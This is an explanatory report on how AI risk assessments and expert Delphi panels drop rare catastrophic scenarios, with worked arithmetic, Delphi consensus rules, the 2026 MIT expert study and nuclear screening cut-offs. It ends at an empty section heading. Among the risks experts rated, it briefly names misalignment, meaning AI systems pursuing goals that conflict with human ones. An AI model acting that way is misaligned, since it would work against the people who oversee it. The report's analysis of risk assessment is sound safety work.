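# How AI risk assessments drop rare catastrophic scenarios, and which rules keep them

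## Why risk assessments drop scenarios and what a wrong cut costs

A risk assessment is a structured attempt to find out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely and how harmful each outcome would be, and whether to act on it. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on them for decades. Developers of the most capable AI systems adopted them more recently, usually under a published policy called a safety framework, and lawmakers have begun to build on these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two legal regimes that refer to them, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53. SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a framework.

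AI risk assessments examine scenarios, each of which describes a way harm could come about, from cause to outcome. The chain of steps from cause to harm is the scenario's pathway. An assessor may start with hundreds of scenarios and study only a handful, and most of those dropped deserve to be. The problem is tail scenarios, which assessors judge unlikely but whose harm would be catastrophic. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, use "catastrophic" loosely to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Common reasons for dropping a scenario are that few people believe it, it is improbable, or no one knows how to test for it. These reasons apply especially strongly to tail scenarios.

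### The stages of an assessment

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. The NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, written for the Australian state's agencies, has short definitions that follow the standard. Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. Analysis means understanding their nature and level. Evaluation means deciding what action, if any, to take, and treatment is the action itself.

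Screening removes scenarios by stated criteria, after risks are identified and before they are analysed in detail. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, calls this step "preliminary analysis" in *Risk management* (2009), a catalogue of assessment techniques that it revised in 2019. The organisation can treat a screened risk at once without further study, set it aside as insignificant, or send it on for detailed assessment.

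Suppose that during identification, someone on an assessment team describes how an AI model with good biological knowledge could help a terrorist make and release a pathogen. At screening, the team decides whether the scenario merits weeks of work. If it does, analysts test what the model can do, ask specialists how much the model's help would matter, and estimate the scenario's probability and death toll. Evaluation compares these estimates with the level of risk the company has said it will accept. The company may then restrict access to the model, delay its release or go ahead.

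The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the AI Act, follows nearly the same sequence. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers who sign it commit to identifying systemic risks and developing scenarios for each one. For each identified risk, they gather outside information, evaluate the model, trace how harm might unfold, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as a cycle that developers repeat until every identified risk reaches an acceptable level. If developers drop a danger at the first stage, they can complete the cycle without developing scenarios for it, testing for it or estimating its risk.

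Cuts can begin even earlier, in the planning stage that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places before identification. In that stage, an organisation settles the scope of the assessment and the criteria for judging risks. IEC wants screening to follow criteria set then, so the rule that removes a scenario may exist before anyone has described the scenario.

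### Why some cutting is unavoidable

No team could study every AI risk scenario. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 AI risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. At one week per entry, a single analyst would need about 33 years, and a team of five would need between six and seven. Many entries overlap because writers use different words for the same concern, so there are fewer distinct risks than entries. But one risk can also contain many scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier AI risk may involve a family of interacting harmful scenarios, with no single dominant one.

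According to the IEC, a team's skills and capacity, the time available, and the budget for outside help affect how an organisation can assess its risks. Screening is meant to direct those resources to the most important risks. This is a good reason to screen, and the arguments for keeping rare scenarios don't refute it.

Screeners need some idea of a scenario's likelihood and severity to decide whether it warrants analysis, but analysis is supposed to supply that information. So the estimate that determines whether a scenario is kept is often the one made with the least effort, and for tail scenarios it is also the least reliable. IEC notes that any estimate of an event's probability is very uncertain when the event has occurred very seldom, and that a record of zero occurrences does not justify assuming it will never happen. Ziosi and colleagues find the same shortage of data in AI, where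 historical data on improbable, severe risks are sparse or absent and the use of expert judgement as a substitute remains underexplored.

IEC's 2009 guidance gives rare catastrophes little protection at the screening stage. Its only caution there is against screening out small risks that occur often and add up. Elsewhere, it says a single estimate may be enough for a decision when the probability looks extremely low, which lets a team dismiss a scenario without asking how many people it would kill. In its discussion of consequences, IEC does say that a focus on very large outcomes is sometimes appropriate, but a team that reads only the passage on screening will miss that advice.

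### Two errors and their price

Screeners can go wrong in two ways. They can keep a scenario that deserved no work, or they can drop one that mattered.

Keeping too many scenarios takes staff time that could have gone to other scenarios. Analysts usually discover this error, because they study the scenario, find little in it and stop. Dropping a scenario that mattered allows harm that studying it, and acting on the findings, would have prevented. The process doesn't naturally correct this error, because no one gathers evidence about a scenario once it is off the list, and the lack of evidence can then look like a reason for having removed it.

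Expected loss puts both errors on one scale. It is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

expected loss = p × L

Here p is the probability over a stated period and L is the size of the harm, measured below in deaths. If a scenario has several possible outcomes, the assessor multiplies the harm from each by its probability and adds the results. A 10% chance of 50 deaths and a separate 1% chance of 1,000 deaths give 5 + 10 = 15 expected deaths.

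Now let s be the share of the expected loss that study and action would prevent. Dropping the scenario means failing to prevent an expected loss of s × p × L. That loss grows in proportion to L, while keeping the scenario takes some weeks of work, about the same whether L is a hundred deaths or a million. A small p is therefore not enough to justify dropping a scenario when the possible harm is very large.

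Multiplying likelihood by consequence can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same expected loss. *Risk management* (2021), Standards Malaysia's unchanged adoption of IEC's 2019 revision, warns that this loses information. It says assessors may add a weighting factor to compensate, but should use it with care. It also acknowledges that an average obscures unlikely but severe consequences, although it leaves techniques for extreme values out of its scope. Expected loss is best used as a minimum test. It can show that a scenario is too large to drop on likelihood alone, but not whether a million deaths in one event are worse than the same number spread over many.

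### Three invented scenarios

The panel and figures in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Twenty experts rate three scenarios that could occur over the next five years. Each harm either happens in full or not at all.

| Scenario | Experts | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected loss if these experts are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
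| A | 17 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| C | 1 (states no pathway) | 5% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| C | 19 | 0% | 1,000,000 | 0 |

If the seventeen sceptics are right about A, its expected loss is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths, the same as B's. If the three supporters are right, it is 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 deaths, 500 times as many. Yet most panels would find B easier to keep, because everyone agrees on it and it has an even chance of happening.

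Suppose the team has time to study only one of the two scenarios, and that the study would lead to action preventing a tenth of the expected loss. Studying B prevents 10 expected deaths. Studying A prevents 10 if the sceptics are right and 5,000 if the supporters are. Choosing B therefore results in 4,990 more expected deaths than choosing A if the supporters are right, and makes no difference if the sceptics are. The two choices tie on the sceptics' view only because of the numbers used here. If the sceptics had said 0.001%, A's expected loss on their view would be 10, and choosing A by mistake would result in 9 more expected deaths than choosing B, which is still far fewer than 4,990.

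Even if the team gives the supporters only a 1% chance of being right and the sceptics 99%, A's expected loss is 500 + 99 = 599 deaths, about six times B's.

An obvious objection is that anyone can write "5%" and "one million" on a form, as someone did for C. C is hardly a scenario, because it doesn't describe how the harm would come about. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks a risk into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence, and maps the steps between them. In Chin's example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. C has only the consequence, so an analyst cannot check its steps and an engineer cannot block them. Chin observes that writers mostly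 describe extinction risks from AI in comparatively vague terms, without step-by-step accounts.

Even so, a 1% chance that C's lone supporter is right yields an expected loss of 500 deaths, which again exceeds B's. A panel that ranked scenarios only by expected loss would have to put an unexplained hunch above an even chance of 200 deaths, and a few imaginative members could fill the list with such hunches. The nineteen zeros are also questionable. Zero multiplied by any harm is zero, so an expert who enters it is claiming that the size of the harm cannot matter, which is a very strong claim about something no one has described. A sensible rule should treat A and C differently, and expected loss alone cannot do that.

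### What makes a cut quiet

A cut is quiet when no one records the scenario, the reason for removing it, or the person who decided. Suppose the panel's chair removes C and writes, "No pathway given; reopen if anyone supplies one," with a name and a date. A later reader can find C, dispute the reason and ask the chair about it. Now suppose A is missing from the list at the panel's next meeting, with no note. A reader of the final assessment can't tell whether the panel examined and rejected A or never thought of it, and when new evidence arrives, nobody knows there is a decision to revisit.

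Established guidance advises against this. IEC asks assessors to document the assumptions and results of screening. The 2019 text republished by Standards Malaysia lists justifying decisions and providing an audit trail among the purposes of records. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues want the risk register, the organisation's running list of risks, to state its scope, assumptions and methods, and they want successive versions kept. The most demanding advice comes from construction and other large projects. The National Academies' *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005) advises recording any potential risk that anyone identifies, whether or not the rest of the group considers it significant. On that advice, A and C would both go into the record, whatever happened to them afterwards.

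Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the published risk frameworks of twelve AI developers and found that nine monitor only two to four areas of risk, mostly without explaining why they left others out. On documenting the reasons for exclusion, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%, the score for barely acknowledging the matter. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.) No company published the probability or severity scores behind its priorities, so outsiders cannot calculate the expected loss from any risk a company omitted. Cohere did at least explain why it rejected several areas, including radiological and nuclear risks. It considered research into them methodologically immature, and outsiders can contest that reasoning because Cohere published it.

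These scores cover only published policies, and a company may keep fuller records in private. In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced the version of its policy that was reviewed. The finding is good evidence that outsiders cannot see most exclusions, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies.

### The order of the decisions

A tail scenario can be dropped at several stages. The organisers of an expert panel decide how votes and estimates count, for example by setting a consensus threshold, the share of the panel that must agree before an item stays. Someone may then set a likelihood cut-off and exclude every scenario below it. The people who write the risk register choose which version of the worst case to describe and how many years to look ahead, and they tend to write down what comes readily to mind. An AI developer then applies its relevance criteria, the conditions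 a danger must meet before the safety framework covers it. Last, the people who plan tests of the model choose which harmful behaviours to look for.

The risk of dropping a scenario accumulates across the five decisions. If a scenario had an 80% chance of being kept at each decision, independently of the others, its chance of being kept at all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

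## Deciding how expert votes and estimates count

The organisers of an expert panel choose a counting rule, often before recruiting anyone. Some panels vote on which scenarios deserve more work, while others estimate probabilities, which the organisers combine into a single figure. In both cases, the rule strongly influences whether the assessment keeps a scenario like A, which only three of twenty experts take seriously.

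### How a Delphi study works

Many panels use the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with the reasons people gave, then ask the same questions again so that each expert can change or keep their answers. Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty (2021), in *‘More of an art than a science’?*, say two or three rounds work best, because participants tire of more.

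Anonymity is the Delphi method's main attraction. *The COMET Handbook*, a 2017 guide to choosing what clinical trials should measure, recommends it to avoid the influence of dominant individuals. Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine*, add that panellists can change their minds without admitting it in public. Anonymity ought to make it easier for a junior specialist to argue for an unpopular pathway. But most organisers run a Delphi study to reach agreement, and they differ widely in how they handle items the panel doesn't agree on.

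### Counting votes

The most common rule is percentage agreement. Panellists rate each item, for example from 1 to 5 for importance. The organisers decide which ratings count as support, perhaps 4 and 5, and keep the item if the share of panellists giving those ratings reaches the consensus threshold. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus as percentage agreement, generally with a threshold of 70%, 75% or 80%.

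At a 70% threshold, a panel of 20 keeps an item if at least 14 members support it. Suppose that 15% of the experts in a field recognise a certain pathway, that the organisers draw their panel at random from the field, and that only the people who recognise the pathway vote for it. The chance of 14 or more votes is

P(keep) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k supporters from 20 people. The sum is about 0.000000046, so the panel keeps the pathway between four and five times in 100 million. The chance rises steeply as more of the field recognises the pathway:

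| Share of the field that recognises the pathway | Chance that the panel keeps it |
|---|---|
| 15% | 4.6 in 100 million |
| 30% | 1 in 3,800 |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 61% |

The vote measures how widely experts know of a pathway, not whether it would work. If a scenario depends on an obscure weakness in how laboratories screen DNA orders, few people outside that speciality will know of it. The figures in the table hold only for a single vote by a random panel. An organiser can improve the odds by inviting the right specialists, and members of a Delphi panel can learn from one another between rounds. Even so, three supporters in a panel of 20 would have to win over 11 of the other 17.

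Some organisers look instead at how far the answers spread around the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. *Using a mixed method to develop consensus-based aims, contents, intended learning outcomes*, a study that designed a course on epilepsy, gives a typical example. Panellists rated items from 1 to 9. The researchers included an item if its median was 7 or more and its interquartile range was 2 or less, and excluded it if its median was 3 or less with the same limit on the range. The interquartile range is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the ordered list and the answer three-quarters of the way up, so it takes no account of how extreme the top quarter of the answers are.

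If 17 panellists rate scenario A at 2 and three rate it at 9, the median is 2 and the interquartile range is zero. The rule counts this as a consensus to exclude A, and would do so even with a fourth supporter. The standard deviation, which uses every answer, would be about 2.5, showing the split.

Organisers also drop items between rounds, because long questionnaires drive people away. *A study protocol for international consensus guidelines on music therapy* uses a strict rule that discards any statement supported by fewer than 60% of panellists. *Practice Areas, Skills, and Core Competencies of Advanced Practice Physiotherapists* uses a gentler one, which drops items with 30% support or less immediately and items with 31% to 69% support if another round doesn't raise it. Both rules would drop A, with its 15% support, after the first rating. The seventeen sceptics would never get to rate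 it again after reading the supporters' reasons, even though letting panellists reconsider is the purpose of a Delphi study.

*A Standardised Core Outcome Set for Measurement and Reporting Sedentary Behaviour* acknowledges this danger and uses a looser test between rounds, dropping an item only if at least half the panel rated it low and no more than 15% rated it high. Three supporters in 20 are exactly 15%, so A would still be dropped, but with a fourth supporter it would reach the next round. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* keeps the items that never reached consensus and reports them as areas of divergence. A variant called the policy Delphi treats disagreement as a result. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a policy Delphi with 29 European experts on AI. Its first round aimed to find the issues on which they disagreed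 most.

Drumm and colleagues pass on a suggestion that matters of life and death may call for a threshold of 100% agreement, and matters of preference for 51%. Whether this protects tail scenarios depends on the question the panel votes on. Requiring unanimity will remove nearly all the gravest scenarios if members vote on whether to keep each one, but if they vote on whether to drop it, one objector is enough to keep it.

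Veugelers and colleagues note that different definitions of consensus can give dramatically different results on the same data. But they estimated that raising the threshold from 70% to 80% would have changed little in their study, because agreement on an item tended to grow when it went to another round. That is reassuring if panellists changed their minds for good reasons.

### What feedback does to a minority

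Veugelers and colleagues describe a panel of 20 Dutch emergency physicians who were setting minimum standards for emergency departments, with a 70% threshold for consensus. In the first round on medical specialists, only 15% thought that a department could do without a plastic surgeon. An ordinary rule would have closed the question there, with 85% agreement. But the organisers had promised to revise the answer options whenever two panellists made similar suggestions, even after consensus. They added the option that a department needs no plastic surgeon of its own if one is available in the region, and 95% of the panel ended up agreeing that a surgeon was unnecessary. This condition made the minority's position acceptable, and the panel could consider it only because the question was still open.

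Feedback more often pulls panellists towards the majority. Drumm and colleagues report that the people furthest from the average after the first round move the most, and towards it. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which panellists were more likely to converge on the group's opinion when they learned that agreement was above 75%. Scenario A's sceptics, at 85%, are above that threshold. Three intensive-care researchers, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini, argue in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* (2026) that seeing which way the majority leans can suppress legitimate dissent even when everyone is anonymous. *(Con)Figuring out influence*, a Delphi study of decisions in emergency departments, acknowledges that its own participants may have changed their answers in the mistaken belief that the majority must be right.

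Dropouts can also skew the consensus. Nasa and colleagues point out that people who withdraw between rounds may disagree with the panel more than those who stay, while the final consensus counts only those who stay. If one of A's three supporters leaves a panel of 20, support falls from 15% to 10.5% (2 of 19), even though nobody has changed their mind.

Panellists who move towards the majority may be right to do so, because the disagreement of seventeen informed colleagues is evidence. But a panellist can't tell from a count of seventeen against three whether the seventeen found a flaw in the pathway or had never heard of it.

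### Information that only one member holds

In 1985, the American psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups make good use of information that only some members have. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the strongest on the full set of facts. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, the experimenters divided the facts among the members. In one version, each member read all of the best candidate's weaknesses but only two of that candidate's eight strengths, a different two for each member. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know.

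When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the same information was divided among the members. Discussion did not close this gap because members mostly talked about the facts they all knew.

Later research has confirmed the effect many times. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Groups that brought out more of their members' separate facts made better decisions. Whether they talked face to face or through computers made no detectable difference. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a partial remedy in 2006: groups did better when their members disagreed at the outset, even if nobody favoured the right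 answer at first.

A tail scenario can easily become a hidden profile. Suppose one panel member knows what the model can do, a second knows which laboratory step used to stop amateurs, and a third knows that a supplier has stopped checking its customers. Each of them alone would rate the scenario as unlikely. The comparison is limited because the experimenters who studied hidden profiles designed their tasks so that the scattered facts pointed to the right answer, while on a real panel a fact known to only one person may be wrong or irrelevant.

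A Delphi study could avoid the problem, since its organisers can circulate a reason to all the panellists even if only one of them gave it. It is hard to tell whether organisers usually do this, because 62% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review did not report how they analysed panellists' free-text answers.

### Combining probability estimates

Organisers who ask for probabilities avoid the all-or-nothing character of a vote, but they still have to combine the answers. Here are three ways to do it for scenario A, with its three estimates of 5%, seventeen estimates of 0.01% and one million possible deaths:

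| Method | Combined probability | Expected deaths | Expected deaths if one sceptic says 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01% | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric mean | 0.025% | 254 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.76% | 7,585 | 7,580 |

The arithmetic mean is about 76 times the median, and the experts' opinions are the same in every row.

The median of 20 answers lies halfway between the tenth and the eleventh. Both are 0.01%, so the supporters' estimates don't affect the median. Even if they had all said 90%, the result would still be 100 deaths.

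To calculate the geometric mean, the organisers multiply the 20 estimates together and take the twentieth root. This method works in ratios, so a step from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as a step from 1% to 10%. That suits small probabilities, where people often disagree by factors of ten or a hundred. However, if one person answers 0, the result is zero regardless of the other nineteen answers. Organisers can replace zeros with a tiny number, but their choice of number affects the result. A's expected loss is about 202 deaths if they treat the zero as one in a million, and about 143 if they treat it as one in a billion.

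The arithmetic mean, the sum of the estimates divided by 20, is the expected loss for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. A 15% chance of 50,000 deaths and an 85% chance of 100 deaths give an expected loss of 7,500 + 85 = 7,585 deaths.

Drumm and colleagues advise using the median when answers are skewed, because outliers disproportionately affect the mean. This is good advice for a question about the usual dose of a medicine, where an outlier is probably a mistake. But with a rare catastrophic scenario, the outliers are the reason for the dispute, and using the median decides the dispute in advance by giving them little weight.

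The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, since one panellist who answers 50%, whether sincerely or not, raises the average of a panel of 20 by about 2.5 percentage points. It also gives scenario C, the hunch with no stated pathway, a probability of 0.25% and an expected loss of 2,500 deaths based on one person's answer. An assessor deciding whether a scenario is too large to drop should calculate the arithmetic mean, but also look at the separate answers and the reasons for the highest ones.

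### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest application of the method to AI risk so far. It reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

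The panel worked from a fixed list of the 24 risk categories in the AI risk repository. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

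For vulnerability and responsibility, the team set a demanding consensus rule. At least 90% of the answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to fall on the median itself. (A supplement to the paper gives the second figure as 50%.) On a panel of 20, three experts more than one point from the median would be enough to prevent consensus. The team used the rule only to label results and kept risks that failed it. Consensus was much more common at the ends of the scale. Experts reached it on 81% of ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

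The team set no threshold for severity. They reported the average of the experts' probability distributions, arguing that a single rating would hide each expert's uncertainty and that the usual thresholds don't suit distributions. This average is again the arithmetic mean, so a minority that expects catastrophe affects the result. Assuming nothing changes, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With practical efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

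In these figures, "catastrophic" outcomes include more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, and harms such as a global collapse of democracy, so a 20% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 20% chance of more than a million deaths.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about severity in the tails. Typical scores clustered around "substantial", but experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed more about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones), dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare than about risks with a historical record, such as cybercrime. Experts would therefore have missed a consensus threshold for severity most often on the probability of catastrophe, which matters most for tail scenarios.

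An average also doesn't show how widely the experts' estimates differ. The mean estimate for the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. Everyone on the panel could have said about 21.5%, or a quarter could have said 80% and the rest 2%. The team has published the data, so other researchers can check which description is closer.

The team also asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. If the team had kept only the risks chosen by 70% of the panel, or even by half, it would have kept none.

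These choices only partly matched the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may come to mind too readily, or that people worry about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The two rankings also come from different groups, since everyone chose top concerns but only self-declared specialists rated severity.

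AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could themselves be harmed, was on the list of 24 risks but is missing from the main charts. None of the severity scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system, so the organisers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but added that otherwise people might cause far more suffering than all factory farming to date, a tail scenario the scale had no place for. The team explained the omission, put the ratings in a supplement and warned readers not to take low scores to mean that the risk is unimportant, so readers can dispute the decision.

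A fixed list of categories also limits what experts' answers can show. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with a commercial chatbot, and experts gave one set of answers for the whole category. Saeri and colleagues accepted this because a finer division would have overburdened the panel. An assessor can use the study to help decide which categories deserve attention, but not to learn which scenarios within a category the experts would have kept.

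In other respects, the design treated minority opinions well. Between rounds, panellists could read their colleagues' comments in full as well as in summary. The organisers also pre-filled each person's earlier answers. In an experiment that Schifano and Niederberger describe, experts who could see their previous answer were less likely to change it.

### How the severity score compresses catastrophe

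The study ranks risks by a severity score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, explains the calculation. Severity levels run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and a risk's score is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each level. A risk with a 20% probability of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5 scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

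The calculation treats the levels as equally spaced, but the harms they represent are not. Level 3 (substantial harm) means 1 to 99 deaths, level 4 (severe harm) means up to a million, and level 5 (catastrophe) means anything from more than a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence. A risk that experts think is equally likely to cause substantial or severe harm, with no chance of catastrophe, scores 3.5. A second risk with a 75% chance of substantial harm and a 25% chance of catastrophe also scores 3.5.

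Similarly, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to build AI) all scored 3.49 in the results. But their average chances of catastrophe were 21.5%, 21.0% and 16.6%, respectively.

The effect is greatest for very unlikely disasters. If experts move one percentage point of probability from negligible to catastrophic, the score rises by 0.04, whether the catastrophe is a million deaths or the death of all eight billion people. Expected deaths rise by 10,000 in the first case and 80 million in the second. Saeri and colleagues printed the probability of catastrophe beside the score, which lets readers see part of what the score leaves out. A risk register that copies only the ranking omits that probability.

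### The case for consensus, and who is better calibrated

Experts in the minority are often mistaken, though they sometimes have something to teach the majority. Suppose each of 20 experts has an independent 10% chance of flagging a worthless scenario because of a misreading, a bad day or a private obsession. A rule that kept every scenario with at least one supporter would keep 88% of the worthless ones. Requiring 70% of the experts to support a scenario would remove practically all of them. Delphi rounds also clear up disagreements that arise only from different readings of a definition. An organisation with two analysts has good reason to want both fewer worthless scenarios and fewer misunderstandings.

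Consensus also limits the influence of specialists, who may overrate the dangers they study. Drumm and colleagues cite a warning from Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff, the editors of a standard book on the method, that a specialist is not necessarily the best forecaster. Saeri and colleagues concede that their panel may lean towards alarm. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated only the fields in which that worry is likely to be strongest. Saeri and colleagues also cite research on long-range forecasting in which experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting events that can be checked within a few months or years.

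The best-known comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues had experts and superforecasters debate for months and paid them for persuasive arguments. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The 2026 panel's estimates are harder to compare with those of forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for catastrophe by 2030, far below their own panel's figures, but those tournaments counted only events that kill hundreds of millions of people. The paper also describes the panel's results as within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms. This is weak support, because the platform question it cites has a threshold of 1,000 deaths and the panel's was a million.

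In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored the forecasts on questions whose answers were known by then, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason not to give the experts' estimates less weight automatically, at least on the speed of AI progress. The experts could still be wrong about extinction, since someone can foresee what a model will be able to do and misjudge how much harm will result.

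Direct evidence on tail scenarios will come slowly. Suppose an assessor gives A's supporters a 15% chance of being right, and five years pass without the disaster. The supporters gave five disaster-free years a 95% probability and the sceptics gave them 99.99%, so the assessor should lower the supporters' chance only from 15% to about 14.4%.

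## Setting a minimum likelihood

Once a panel has estimated how likely each scenario is, an assessor can set a minimum probability and drop every scenario below it. The effects of this rule are easier to study in nuclear power than in AI, because nuclear regulators and industry bodies put their cut-offs in writing.

### The nuclear cut-offs

The nuclear industry's usual measure is core damage frequency. *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, a 2020 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines it as the total frequency of accidents in which the reactor core loses its water, heats up and suffers severe damage, with enough of the core involved to harm people off the site if released. A core damage frequency of 1 in a million per year means an average of one such accident per million years of operation.

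Assessors calculate a hazard's contribution to the yearly risk of core damage by multiplying the hazard's frequency by the chance that it leads to core damage. If a severe flood reaches a plant once in 10,000 years and would damage the core one time in 50, it contributes 1/10,000 × 1/50, or 2 in a million per year.

Before calculating anything in detail, assessors screen the hazards that could strike from outside. EPRI's *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, guidance from a research institute for the power industry, starts with a catalogue of 68: about 50 natural, 12 man-made and 6 others. An assessor can drop a hazard without a calculation if any of these conditions holds:

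- The hazard cannot occur at the site, such as a tsunami far inland.
- It develops so slowly that staff can protect the plant in time.
- The plant's design already covers another hazard that is at least as intense.
- Even at its greatest credible intensity, it cannot damage equipment that the plant needs for a safe shutdown.

If none applies, the assessor can still drop a hazard if it contributes less than 1 in a million per year to core damage frequency, or if it occurs less than once in 100,000 years and has less than a 10% chance of causing core damage. The second test is another form of the first, because 10% of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in a million.

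EPRI lowers the cut-off near a "cliff edge", a point at which a slightly stronger hazard does far more harm. For example, water just above the top of a flood wall can disable pumps and backup generators together, as the 2011 tsunami did at Fukushima, while slightly lower water may do no damage. Lowering the cut-off works only if someone knows where the edge is. In *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium*, Golovchuk and Van Opstal (2018) normally drop a hazard that occurs less than once in a million years, but near a cliff edge they drop it only if it occurs less than once in 10 million years.

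The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) lists a Swiss cut-off of 1 in a billion per year, a thousand times lower than the American one. Many of the documents it surveyed give no reason for their number, and nearly all leave uncertainty out of screening. Most don't specify whether an assessor should compare the cut-off with the mean estimate, the median or an upper bound. For scenario A in the last section, the mean was about 76 times the median, so the choice of estimate could determine whether a tail scenario is kept.

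### Adding up what was dropped

EPRI's numerical criteria apply to one hazard at a time. If each of the 68 hazards in the catalogue contributed just under 1 in a million per year, an assessor could drop them all, even though together they would contribute almost 68 in a million per year.

This total is an upper bound. A real plant's total would be far lower, because many hazards cannot occur at a given site and most of the rest contribute far less than the cut-off. Of the 97 hazards that Golovchuk and Van Opstal considered, 18 could not occur at either Belgian site.

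Still, the bound is uncomfortably high. American regulators let a plant make voluntary changes based on its risk assessment only while its total core damage frequency stays below about 1 in 10,000 per year. One hazard at the cut-off would use up 1% of that limit, so 68 of them would use up 68%. The NRC wants assessors to survey hazards widely so that they don't inadvertently exclude significant contributors, and a group of hazards can be a significant contributor even when no single hazard in it is.

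Assessors can fix this by keeping a running total of the risk from the hazards they screen out. To keep the combined risk of all 68 hazards under 1 in a million per year, they could allow each one about 1.5 in 100 million per year.

Even a running total misses combinations of hazards. Choi, Itoi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards*, give the example of a chemical release near a plant. Assessors may drop it when they consider it alone, but it could keep operators from reaching equipment that another hazard has damaged. A catalogue of 68 hazards contains 2,278 pairs, so assessors have to screen the combinations too, and Choi and colleagues found no settled procedure for doing so.

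### Splitting a hazard

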